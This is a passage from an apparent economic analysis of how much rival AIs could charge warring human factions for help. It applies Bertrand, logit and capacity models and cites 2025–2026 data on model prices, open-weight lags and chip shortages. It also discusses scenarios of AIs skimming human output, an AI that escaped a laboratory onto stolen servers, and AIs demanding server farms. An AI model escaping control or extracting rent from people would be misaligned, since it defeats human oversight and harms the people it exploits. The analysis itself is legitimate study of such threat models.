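where δ, between 0 and 1, is the value the AI puts on income one period from now compared with the same income today. If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the AI will skim as long as δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan, and concludes that competition for humans would produce a "market for theft" in which AIs compete by taking less.

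The argument is like the Bertrand result in that a second AI helps people by giving them somewhere else to go, but it doesn't establish how much better their terms would be. Thompson assumes in a footnote that the rival AI takes less, perhaps because it wants less zinc or is more benevolent. An identical AI would want just as much zinc and be no more benevolent. If it also took just as much, people would gain nothing by moving to its area and couldn't credibly threaten to leave.

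Thompson also considers a single AI with no rivals, which holds back because people who lose everything stop producing. The condition for restraint is the same formula as in the case with rival AIs. The model therefore doesn't show that adding a second AI makes the first take less than a patient monopolist would.

Thompson's AIs also don't bid against each other. The amount they skim is fixed at T, and humans get nothing in return for it even when competition works. In the running example, X and Y undercut each other until their rent is gone. This is partly because Thompson's AIs can take what they want, while X and Y can only sell their help. But a faction that X already controls may be unable to leave for Y.

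Thompson accepts that the protection fails if people can't move, if the AIs collude or if one is much stronger than the rest. Having many AIs could also make matters worse. If each has only a weak hold on the humans' zinc, it may expect just one chance to take any, and so have no reason to leave some for later. Thompson answers that people could then refuse to produce more than they need for themselves unless an AI pays in advance.

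### Companies that sell the same model

Today's market offers a partial test of the Bertrand result. Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Any company with suitable hardware can then run the model and sell access to it. Hosts selling the same model in this way are about as close as the market comes to identical AIs.

In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied such hosts in the last quarter of 2025, using data from AI Ping, a service that directs customers' requests to different hosts. AI Ping listed 29 hosts, 24 of which offered at least one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Most hosts' list prices for popular models were within 5% of the official price.

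The hosts' prices had converged, but not necessarily on cost. Bertrand competition would produce similar prices, but so would hosts all copying the developer's price without trying to undercut each other. Li and colleagues describe the prices as anchored to the official ones, and they had no data on the hosts' costs.

Some hosts did charge much less. Li and colleagues compared the official price of one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, with what customers paid when AI Ping chose the host. Over about 1.5 million requests, they paid 4,577 yuan instead of 7,355, or 37.8% less. Unless the cheaper hosts were losing money, the official price was well above what it cost them to run the model. If all customers could switch freely and cared only about price, a gap that large shouldn't last.

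Customers had other things to care about, because the hosts differed much more in service than in price:

- Speed varied widely. Choosing among hosts raised the average output speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90% compared with using the developer's own service.
- Some hosts responded too slowly in fewer than 0.3% of cases, even with more than a million requests, while others came close to 5% with less traffic.
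- Hosts accepted different amounts of text at once. A host with too low a limit is useless for a long document, however cheap it is.
- Some hosts reported failed requests as successes, which makes it hard for a customer's software to recover.

About 77% of the default settings for choosing a host put performance first. That makes sense when prices are nearly equal, and it suggests that hosts competed for customers on speed and reliability as well as price. So two AIs with the same weights might not give a faction the same help, and a faction at war could reasonably pay more for the copy that answers faster or fails less often.

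Several of the study's researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, which has an interest in showing that choosing among hosts saves money. The researchers also did not check that every host was running the same weights. Hosts can compress a model to make it cheaper to run, so part of the 37.8% may come from hosts serving a slightly worse model.

### The long fall in token prices

Prices have also fallen across the wider market. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost $60 per million input tokens in June 2020, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far better model that cost $0.10 in February 2025, or 600 times less. Prices halved about every 1.1 years among the cheapest class of models and about every 1.5 years in the middle class.

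Du argues that competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices around May 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4o that month at $5, compared with $30 for GPT-4. DeepSeek entered with a model at $0.14, and OpenAI followed in July with GPT-4o mini at $0.15. The price trend shows a statistically significant break at the start of May (p = 0.005).

The timing of the break fits a price war, but the evidence for that cause is weak. The test uses only 60 prices, 16 of them from before the break. Du also tried many possible dates and chose the one with the strongest result, which makes the break look more certain than it is.

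Du's own figures also point to technology. Better software and model design account for essentially all of the fall in costs, and technical progress was fastest during 2024, when competition was supposed to be taking over from technology. But Du measures that progress by comparing models' quality with their prices, so if a company cut its price by accepting a smaller profit, the cut would count as technical progress. The data therefore don't show how much of the fall came out of the sellers' rent.

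Even a fall in prices caused entirely by lower costs would be some evidence of competition. If the cost of helping a faction dropped from 2 to 0.2, two competing AIs would lower their price to 0.2. A lone AI would still charge each faction 40, because its price depends on what the factions stand to lose. Ordinary monopolists pass on some of their savings because lower prices bring in more customers, but they usually keep a good part. Prices for the cheaper models have fallen so far that sellers can't have kept most of the savings.

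The number of serious competitors grew over the same period. Du estimates that OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34% between early 2023 and early 2026. A standard measure of market concentration, which is 10,000 for a monopoly and 5,000 for two equal firms, fell from 4,558 to 2,086, about the level of five equal firms. These figures are rough because Du had no sales data and estimated the shares indirectly.

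Prices for the most advanced models did not decline as steadily. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, about 30 times the price of GPT-4o. Models trained to reason at length before answering also sold at a large premium until early 2025, when DeepSeek released one at $0.55 while OpenAI's o1 cost $15. The next quarter, OpenAI's newer o3 sold for $10.

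## Measure how interchangeable the AIs are

The high prices of GPT-4.5 and o1 suggest that many buyers did not regard the cheaper models as equivalent. Economists use the term "differentiation" for any difference that makes a buyer prefer one supplier when prices are equal. AIs may differ in quality, where one is better for everyone, or in fit, where each suits different buyers. Both kinds of difference let a supplier charge more than its cost, but which suppliers profit depends on the kind.

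### When one AI is better

Suppose X still gives a faction strength 9, but Y gives only 6. If B has X's help and A has Y's, A wins 6 times in 15, or 40%. With X's help, A would win 50%, so X is worth 10 more to A than Y is. Y will sell at its cost of 2, so X can charge A just under 12, and B the same. X serves both factions at a profit of almost 10 from each, and Y sells nothing.

A lone AI serving both factions would have kept 76. A clearly worse rival with no customers has brought that down to 20.

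X can also make a weaker version of the lone AI's threat by offering A exclusive help and warning that it will help B if A refuses. A expects 60 if it accepts, because B then has to rely on Y, and 40 if it refuses. A will therefore pay X up to 22, which is the 20 it gains by accepting plus the 2 it would otherwise pay Y. After its cost, X keeps 20, the same as it gets by serving both, so it gains nothing by promising exclusivity.

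| Strength with Y's help | Chance of beating a faction that has X | X's premium per faction | X keeps from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 47% | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 40% | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 25% | 25 | 50 |

The premium depends only on the ratio between the two strengths. If r is the strength Y gives divided by the strength X gives, the premium is

50 × (1 − r) ÷ (1 + r)

The premium is 10 whether the AIs' strengths are 90 and 60 or 9 and 6, so progress that makes all AIs stronger at the same rate doesn't change the best one's premium. If X costs more to run than Y, the difference comes out of X's premium.

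### When each AI suits a different faction

Now suppose the two AIs are equally good overall, but X suits faction A better and Y suits faction B better. Perhaps X knows more about A's language and equipment. Each faction values help from the AI that suits it better at 8 more than help from the other, so A values X's help at 40 and Y's at 32.

Y can offer A help at 2, so A will pay X at most 10. X keeps 8 of that, and Y likewise keeps 8 from B. Both AIs earn something here, whereas only the better one did when they differed in quality.

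This may help the factions in the end. An AI identical to X could never earn back the cost of preparing for the war, but if Y can count on 8 from B, it can spend up to 8 on preparing. A faction would rather pay 10 to the AI that suits it than 40 to the only one available.

The figure of 8 assumes that each AI can quote each faction a separate price. If an AI has to charge everyone the same, prices can go higher, because lowering its price to win the rival's customer also lowers what its own customer pays. Suppose both charge 18. To win B, X would have to charge less than 10, and it would then keep slightly less than 8 from each faction, or less than 16 in total. It already keeps 16 from A alone, so it has no reason to cut its price.

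### A formula for many buyers

In a market with many buyers, tastes vary by degrees. Economists often describe such a market with the logit model, in which each buyer's preference for a seller has an average part, which everyone shares, and a random part, which is personal. A seller's share of the buyers is

s = exp((v − p) ÷ μ) ÷ [1 + the sum of exp((v − p) ÷ μ) over all sellers]

where v is what the seller's product is worth on average and p is its price. The 1 stands for the option of buying nothing, which is worth 0. The letter μ (mu) measures the strength of personal tastes, in the same units as the price. When μ is small, nearly everyone takes the best value on offer. When it is large, many buyers stay with a favourite that costs more.

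A seller that raises its price by a small amount earns that amount from every buyer who stays, which is s. It also loses some buyers, and with them its profit per sale. In the logit model, the number it loses is s × (1 − s) ÷ μ for each unit of price. The gain and the loss balance when

price − cost = μ ÷ (1 − s)

A standard test market for experiments with pricing software uses a cost of 1, an average worth of 2 and μ = 0.25. Two equal sellers each serve about 47% of the buyers, and the other 6% buy nothing. The markup is 0.25 ÷ 0.53, or 0.47, so the price is 1.47. Four equal sellers each serve just under a quarter of the buyers, and the price is 1.33.

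| Strength of tastes (μ) | Price with two sellers | Price with four | Price with very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 1.64 | 1.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.47 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

As μ goes to zero, the markup vanishes and the price falls to cost, which is the Bertrand result. When tastes differ, each seller after the second still lowers the price a little, but the markup never falls below μ, no matter how many sellers there are.

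As μ shrinks, the markup vanishes only if the sellers are equally good. If one is better, its share s approaches 100%, so 1 − s also shrinks and the markup approaches its quality premium.

The formula also works for two factions if the AIs don't know which AI each faction prefers. In that case, s is the chance that a faction will choose a given AI. If μ were 4 in the units of the running example, two equal AIs would each charge 8 above cost, and four would each charge about 5.3.

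### What buyers pay for differences today

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on the present market. It combines prices and usage from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models, with records of individual firms from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. It measures each model's intelligence with an index built from eight benchmarks.

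Demirer and colleagues found that, across 152 models, open-weight models (whose developers publish the weights) cost about 87% less than closed models with the same measured intelligence, a figure they round to 90%. Most buyers still kept using closed models, which they would have abandoned if they had thought the two kinds interchangeable. Demirer and colleagues say in their introduction that the open models' share of tokens was consistently below 30%, but their detailed figures show it rising from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and falling back to 25% by December.

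Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, used OpenRouter's internal records and put the open group's share at about a third by late 2025. Some of them work for OpenRouter and the others for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They also found that competition within the open group had increased. Two DeepSeek models accounted for over half of the group's tokens in late 2024, but a year later no single model had more than a quarter.

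So customers were sending most of their work to models that cost several times as much as apparently equal ones. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may miss abilities customers care about, or that customers may value open models less because of weaker brands, privacy worries and poorer support. The closed models may also cost more to run, so part of the price gap may not be rent.

The 90% is an average, and the discount may be smaller at the top of the market. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model in September 2026 was three points behind the closed leader on a similar index and cost 60% as much.

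A faction at war also has more at stake than the average customer. Alex Smolin, an economist interviewed in TSE's *How should AI be priced?* (2026), expects people with little at stake to take the cheap open model and those with a lot at stake to stay with the premium one. He also thinks the leading companies charge software developers less than they could because they put growth ahead of profit. If so, a supplier could charge more than present prices to a buyer desperate for the best model.

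### Are the differences in quality or in fit?

Both kinds appear in the OpenRouter data. Models cost about 3.9% more for each additional point on the intelligence index, which is consistent with a quality premium. But no model led in every kind of work, and models with similar scores led in different kinds. The 2026 version of the study, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, uses only the OpenRouter data and reaches the same conclusion.

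Specialisation leaves a buyer with fewer real alternatives than there are models. Du measured concentration on a scale where a market split equally between two firms scores 5,000. Programming, health and marketing each scored between 3,000 and 5,000, and translation scored close to 8,000. The market as a whole was much less concentrated. A faction that needs one kind of help might find only two or three serious suppliers among dozens.

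New releases suggest the same thing. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* concludes that, across the market, new models seldom draw their customers from other developers. This could mean that customers have strong preferences, but it could equally mean that they find it troublesome to leave their current supplier.

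Firms' habits on Azure are just as hard to interpret. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, yet most of those firms gave over 90% of their work to a single model. A firm might do this because one model suits it far better, or because the models are so alike that dividing the work would bring no benefit. Azure also mostly offered OpenAI's models at the time, so many of these firms were not choosing between rival suppliers.

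The leading models on OpenRouter changed quickly in 2025. The ten most popular in December had about 60% of all tokens, up from about 30% in September and none in February, when they had not yet been released. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held first place among developers at some point in the year. A quality premium in this market lasts for months, which is short for a business but may be long enough to decide a war.

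### How sensitive are buyers to price?

One way to estimate μ in the logit formula is to use the price elasticity, the percentage by which a seller's sales fall when its price rises by 1%. In the logit model, the markup as a share of the price equals 1 divided by the elasticity, so a seller facing an elasticity of 2 would set its price at twice its cost.

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from day-to-day price differences between companies hosting the same open model. They had 32,539 observations, each covering one host, one model and one day. Their preferred estimate is 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22.

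Taken literally, 1.11 would mean that hosts charge ten times their cost. That is hard to believe, because anyone with enough chips can enter the business, and the number of hosts on OpenRouter grew from 27 to 90 in about a year. More likely, customers take longer than a day to react to a price change. A host that cut its price might gain little business in the first week but much more within a year. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many customers, partly by price, so the estimate combines the software's choices with those customers make themselves.

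The estimate also compares identical models running on different companies' computers, so it doesn't measure how readily a customer would switch from one model to a rival. A faction choosing between X and Y would have to make that kind of switch.

### How much do tastes differ?

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) come closer to measuring fit. They used votes from Arena, a website where people submit a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. From about 128,000 such comparisons among 105 models, they estimated how much people value accuracy, length, tables, links and other features, and how much these tastes vary. They then simulated 1,000 users choosing among ten models' answers to 4,916 prompts.

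Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the ten models for the average user, but 53% of users would have been better off with a different one. The benefit of switching was usually small. If every user had their own best model, they would prefer its answer to Gemini's 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no benefit.

Choosing the best of all ten answers for each user and prompt raised the figure to 65%. Some of that gain was luck, because a model answers differently each time. Picking the best of ten answers from Gemini alone produced about two thirds of the gain.

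Fradkin and colleagues also gave Gemini up to four plain instructions based on what each user liked, such as to be brief or to use tables. Users would prefer the result to Gemini's ordinary answer 68% of the time, about the same improvement as access to nine other models.

X keeps its fit premium of 8 from A only as long as Y can't learn to suit A equally well. If A can just tell Y what it wants, X loses most of that premium. Instructions would not remove differences that have other causes, such as access to A's secret files or a record of loyalty to A's enemies.

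The experiment is a limited guide to war. Nearly all of the improvement came from links, emoji, tables and length, with links alone accounting for 42% of it. These features would presumably matter less to a general choosing an AI to plan a campaign. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Fradkin and colleagues scored the new answers using the tastes they had estimated instead of collecting new votes. Arena's visitors pay nothing, so the results can't give a value of μ in money.

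### How close the leading models are

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, which it describes in *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of that scale in November 2026.

The previous generation was almost as close. Lee (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*) gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166, level with Fable 5.1. Epoch's two published scores for Fable 5.1 differ by two points, the same as Lee's gap between first and second place.

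Gaps of this size are well within the index's margin of error. In Epoch AI's data for models up to May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro had 159 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro 157 and Claude Opus 4.7 156. Each score had an interval about 11 points wide, so the index can show that the three companies were close but not reliably which was ahead.

Open-weight models are further behind, but they matter especially to a faction because it can run one on its own chips, so no developer can refuse to serve it or charge it rent. For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on another combined index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch's average lag for the first months of 2026 was four months,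 or 8 index points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

The lag is longer in some of the fields that would matter most in a conflict. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on scores from Epoch's index of hacking and security skills. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a lag of 4 to 7 months for two slightly older open models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

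Converting a lag in months into a price requires an assumption about how fast AI help gains strength. The following figures are inferred from the running example. The best AI gives strength 9, and the open model gives what the best AI gave some months earlier.

| Strength from AI help doubles every | Premium if the open model is 3 months behind | Premium if it is 6.5 months behind |
|---|---|---|
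| 12 months | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| 6 months | 8.6 | 17.9 |
| 3 months | 16.7 | 31.8 |

Nobody knows which row of the table is right, or whether military strength would grow so steadily. But a short lag is not always reassuring, because if progress sped up sharply, the same three months would be worth four times as much to the leading AI.

### Why close scores may not mean a close contest

An overall score can hide large differences in a particular skill. GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, but in Lee's breakdown it was three points behind in software engineering and had a record score in mathematics. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found the same pattern in its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. It came first on their test of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, biology and cybersecurity, but they judged it bad at software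 engineering. If a war depended on one of these fields, a faction would pay for the lead in that field and ignore the overall score.

Benchmarks also measure some abilities better than others. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that test designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models for the tests. They gave six models eleven tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. The top two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65%. In Hong's later test, neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

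Tests whose questions are public may understate how far behind the weaker models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, possibly because some developers trained their models on the public questions. A faction relying on scores from public tests could think its fallback AI was much closer to the best AI than it was.

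The value of a small advantage depends on how the war is decided, so even an accurate score would not be enough to determine it. Suppose again that X gives strength 9 and Y gives 8. Under the proportional rule, the faction with X wins 53% of the time, and X's premium is 2.9. Now suppose the war consists of 101 separate engagements, each following the proportional rule, and the side that wins more of them takes the whole prize. The faction with X then wins the war about 72% of the time, and the premium rises to 22. With 1,001 engagements, that faction wins 97% of the time, and the premium is 47.

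This calculation treats the engagements as independent. In practice, an AI that makes a mistake in one engagement may repeat it in the next, and an opponent can learn to exploit it, so small advantages would add up less reliably. Still, over many rounds, such as a long exchange of cyberattacks, an AI could be a much better ally than a rival that is nearly as capable.

The published scores also cover only models that the public can use. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An AI that escaped from a laboratory might be one of these private models, in which case its rivals would be further behind than the public rankings suggest.

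Benchmark gaps can exaggerate the difference too. In the running example, the factions have almost no strength of their own, so AI help almost entirely determines which one wins. Suppose each faction already had strength 20 from its soldiers and factories, and X added 8 while Y added 5, as before. A faction with Y would then have a 47% chance of beating one with X, and X's premium would fall from 10 to less than 3.

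## Check whether any AI has capacity to spare

Two identical AIs may not compete at all if each already has as much work as it can handle. The Irish economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth raised this objection to Bertrand's model in 1897. Bertrand assumed that a seller that cuts its price can serve everyone who then wants to buy. A seller already at capacity can't take on more customers, so cutting its price only reduces what its existing customers pay.

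### Two AIs or three

Suppose X and Y are equally good, but each can help only one faction. X helps faction A, Y helps faction B, and each charges 40. If Y cuts its price to 39, both factions will prefer Y, but it can still serve only one of them, so it earns 1 less. Neither AI has a reason to cut its price. The factions pay 80 between them, as much as a lone AI could collect, and each faction ends up with 10.

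The price reaches 40 even if the AIs are poor negotiators. If each asked only 20, A could hire both for 40 and leave B without help. A would then expect 90 and have 50 after paying, compared with 30 if it hired only one. B has the same opportunity, so the factions would bid against each other until the price reached 40, which is what a second AI is worth to either of them.

Now a third identical AI, Z, enters, and it can also help one faction. When all three charge 40, one of them has no customer and will offer 39 to get one. The AI it displaces will offer 38, and the undercutting continues until the price falls to 2, as it did when X and Y could each serve both factions. A can no longer easily shut B out, because it would have to hire two AIs it didn't need, and B could outbid it for one of them.

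At the other extreme, there may be only one AI, which can help only one faction. The factions will then bid up to 80 for it, as they would in an auction for exclusive help, but the AI doesn't need to convince anybody that it will turn the loser away.

| Which AIs there are | The factions pay in total | The AIs keep in total |
|---|---|---|
| One, with room for one faction | 80 | 78 |
| Two, each with room for one | 80 | 76 |
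| Two, one with room for both and one with room for one | about 61 on average | 57 |
| Three, each with room for one | 4 | 0 |
| Two, each with room for both | 4 | 0 |

A faction can learn little about what an AI ally can charge just by counting the AIs. Two AIs can charge as much as one would or as little as three would, depending on whether each could take over the other's customers if the other asked for too much.

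### Prices that rise and fall

The middle row of the table, where X has room for both factions and Y for only one, has no stable price. Suppose both AIs start at 40. X can take both factions by charging 39, Y can win one back by charging 38, and the undercutting continues as before until the price reaches about 21. At that price X keeps 38 by serving both factions, the same as it would keep by leaving one to Y and charging the other 40. Below that, X does better by going back to 40. Y then raises its own price to just under 40, and the undercutting starts again.

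Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth price cycle. Researchers have reported similar cycles in petrol prices in many countries, although limited capacity is not the only possible cause.

If the AIs name their prices only once, each must keep its price unpredictable, because the other would undercut a price it could predict. In the standard solution, each picks a price at random between 21 and 40, with X choosing 40 half the time. X keeps 38 on average and Y keeps 19. A rival with room for one faction therefore halves what X could keep by serving both factions alone, but the factions still pay about 15 times what they would if Y had room for both.

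### A test from electricity markets

Electricity regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. Customers need power immediately and can't easily store it, so a power company can raise its price sharply when its competitors are all running at full output. Sheffrin (2002), in *Predicting Market Power Using the Residual Supply Index*, proposed a simple test for the operator of California's grid:

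residual supply index = capacity of all the other suppliers ÷ total demand

If the index is below 1, the other suppliers could not serve every buyer without this one. Economists call such a supplier pivotal, and some buyers have to accept its price or go without.

With two AIs that each have room for one faction, the index for either is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5, so both are pivotal. With three such AIs, the index is 2 ÷ 2, or 1, so none of them is pivotal.

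The test is more useful when the AIs have unequal capacities. Suppose three AIs have capacities of 70, 40 and 20 units of computing. The factions need a total of 50 units in peacetime, 100 in a war and 125 in a desperate war.

| AI | Capacity | Capacity of the others | Index at peace | Index in war | Index in a desperate war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 60 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Y | 40 | 90 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
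| Z | 20 | 110 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.88 |

No AI is pivotal in peacetime. In the war, X and Y are both pivotal, although the three AIs together have 30% more capacity than the factions need. In the desperate war, even Z, which has less than a sixth of the total capacity, is pivotal. A crisis is a bad time to look for a supplier because both factions need more help at once, and the competition between suppliers that a faction relied on in peacetime may disappear.

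A supplier can be pivotal even with a small share of the market. At the peak hour of 2001, California had about 4% more power available than it needed. The largest supplier had less than 8% of the total, but without it the others could have met only 96% of demand, an index of 0.96. Sheffrin warns that standard measures of concentration can miss this, and that electricity companies can charge well above cost even when the usual concentration index is below 2,000. Du's estimate for the AI market in early 2026 was 2,086, so it would offer little reassurance if the sellers had no spare capacity.

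Sheffrin proposed, for discussion only, that the index should stay above 1.1 for at least 95% of the hours in a year. The threshold is higher than 1 because suppliers can push up prices when they are only nearly pivotal, and two of them may act together. Five large suppliers failed the test in 2000, each falling below 1.1 in about 20% to 23% of hours. A small reserve can remove most of the danger. An extra 5,050 megawatts, about a tenth of peak demand, would have cut those shares to between 4% and 6%.

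Sheffrin leaves out any capacity a supplier has already sold at a fixed price, because the supplier can no longer use it to push up the price. If A had reserved 40 of X's 70 before the war, X could withhold only 30, and its index in the war would rise from 0.60 to 1. A's contract would protect B from X too, as long as A could make X honour it.

The index also needs adjusting when one supplier depends on another. If X rents 30 of its 70 units of capacity from Y, Y can withhold 70 units in total, and Y's index drops from 0.90 to 0.60.

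The result also depends on what counts as supply. *Analysis of Structural System-Level Competitiveness*, by the same grid operator, CAISO, found that California's market was probably uncompetitive in 55 hours of 2018. CAISO's own market monitors had found many more, mainly because they made different assumptions about supply and demand.

### What limits an AI's capacity

An AI's supply of chips and electricity limits how many factions it can help at once. Copying the software costs almost nothing, but every running copy needs both. An AI that has escaped onto a few stolen servers may have barely enough computing power to plan one side's campaign.

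A faction may be able to supply the computing itself. The AI in Shulman's scenario asks for server farms, and if each faction provides its own, the AI no longer has to choose between the factions. If two AIs could each run on either faction's servers, Bertrand's model would apply again, with a price of 2. The AI's demand for servers and its limited capacity are then partly the same problem, and a faction with its own chips is in a much stronger position than one without.

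It also matters who owns the scarce chips. Suppose X and Y can rent as many as they like, but a shortage raises the cost of serving a faction from 2 to 20. Competition will bring the price down to 20. The factions pay ten times as much as before, but the AIs still keep nothing, because the extra money goes to the owners of the chips. A shortage adds to an AI's rent only if the AI controls computing that its rivals can't get.

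### How tight computing was in 2026

Developers have to buy much of their computing before they know how many customers they will have. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had too little, which left paying customers with usage limits and outages. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that buying too much could bankrupt it. When Anthropic capped usage at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. A supplier with spare capacity should behave this way in Bertrand's model, although OpenAI competed on usage limits rather than price.

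Limits like these effectively raise the price of each task, because subscribers pay the same monthly fee for less usage. According to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026), the shortage also explains Anthropic's move towards charging by usage.

In May, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* gives the new capacity as over 300 megawatts, available within a month. The company immediately doubled the five-hour limits on its coding tool for most paying subscribers. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, SpaceX's Elon Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" earlier that year. He agreed to the lease after meeting the Anthropic team, and because his own AI company had moved its training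 to a newer site. Spare capacity can evidently move between rivals quickly if its owner wants to sell, but in this case the buildings already existed. Another of Anthropic's deals, with Google and Broadcom, would not begin to deliver capacity until 2027.

Gangwar (2026) reported in *Bad news* that OpenAI restored five-hour limits on two products for Plus subscribers in August, partly to manage its computing resources. This is a weaker sign of shortage because OpenAI also said that casual users were accidentally using up their weekly allowance, and it left its more expensive plans unchanged for now.

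Chip rents rose in the autumn:

- The hourly rent of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, went from $2.69 to $3.28 in a month, a rise of 22%. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, attributed this to companies that could not get enough of the newer chips. Old chips usually get cheaper.
- The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates from October 1. The H100 went from $3.85 to $4.50 and the much newer B300 from $7.85 to $9.50, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.
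- In late November the B300 stood at $10.85, down 5.7% in a week, while the slightly older B200 had risen 4.7% to $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

These figures come from different kinds of data, so they don't form a single trend. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a gap of almost 30% in mid-October between what customers paid for an H100 and the typical advertised rate of $3.53. Advertised rates may overstate what a large customer would pay.

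### Who profited from the shortage

Anthropic's accounts suggest that much of the money went to the owners of the chips. Computing cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to its prospectus (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). That was about 48% of its revenue, and the share rose to 58% in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*).

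Anthropic's costs jumped mainly because it rented computing on short contracts. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that such computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under multi-year deals. Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) puts the quarter's short-term computing at $5 billion, which would be about half of Anthropic's computing spending. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, partly because of a one-off $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. But the adjusted profit margin, which excludes that charge, still fell from 19% to 15%.

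Scarce chips raised Anthropic's costs, but it still lowered some prices. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. A supplier whose customers had no alternatives would have had little reason to offer these reductions, so Anthropic's customers apparently still had some.

Some of the companies that rent out chips also sell AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic with computing and compete with it, and Forlini quotes a warning in the prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". A faction that hired Anthropic to avoid depending on Google might still depend on Google.

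The shortage may not last. NVIDIA reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for its latest quarter, 110% more than a year earlier, so supply is growing quickly even if part of the increase came from higher prices. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, estimated in October that Anthropic's revenue had barely grown from July to September. The company has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, but its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If demand fell short, developers would have idle chips they had already paid for, and it would be worth their while to serve any customer who covered the cost of electricity.

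Nobody publishes how much computing each developer has free, so outsiders can't calculate the residual supply index for advanced AI. The closest substitute is checking whether the leading developers ration their customers at the same time. In April 2026 they did not, since OpenAI offered more when Anthropic offered less. The signs from August and the autumn suggest a tighter market, but not that every supplier was full.

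### Full suppliers can drop other customers

A developer whose chips are all busy can still make room for a faction by turning away other customers. Suppose X and Y are both full, and serving a faction means giving up 10 in profit from ordinary customers. Neither AI will then accept less than 12, the 2 it spends on the faction plus the 10 it gives up. If each can make room for both factions, competition sets the price at 12, which is six times the usual price but far below 40.

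Edgeworth's argument applies in full only if an AI has no other customers to drop, or if the factions need more than all the suppliers could free up. For a small war, today's developers could probably free up enough, because one side's planning and intelligence work would use a tiny part of the computing that now serves the public. In a contest between great powers, demand could have no natural limit, because each side might want as much AI research, cyberattack and weapons design as it could get.

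An escaped AI's capacity limit is more likely to be real, because it has no ordinary customers to turn away and can't openly rent a data centre for a month when it runs short.

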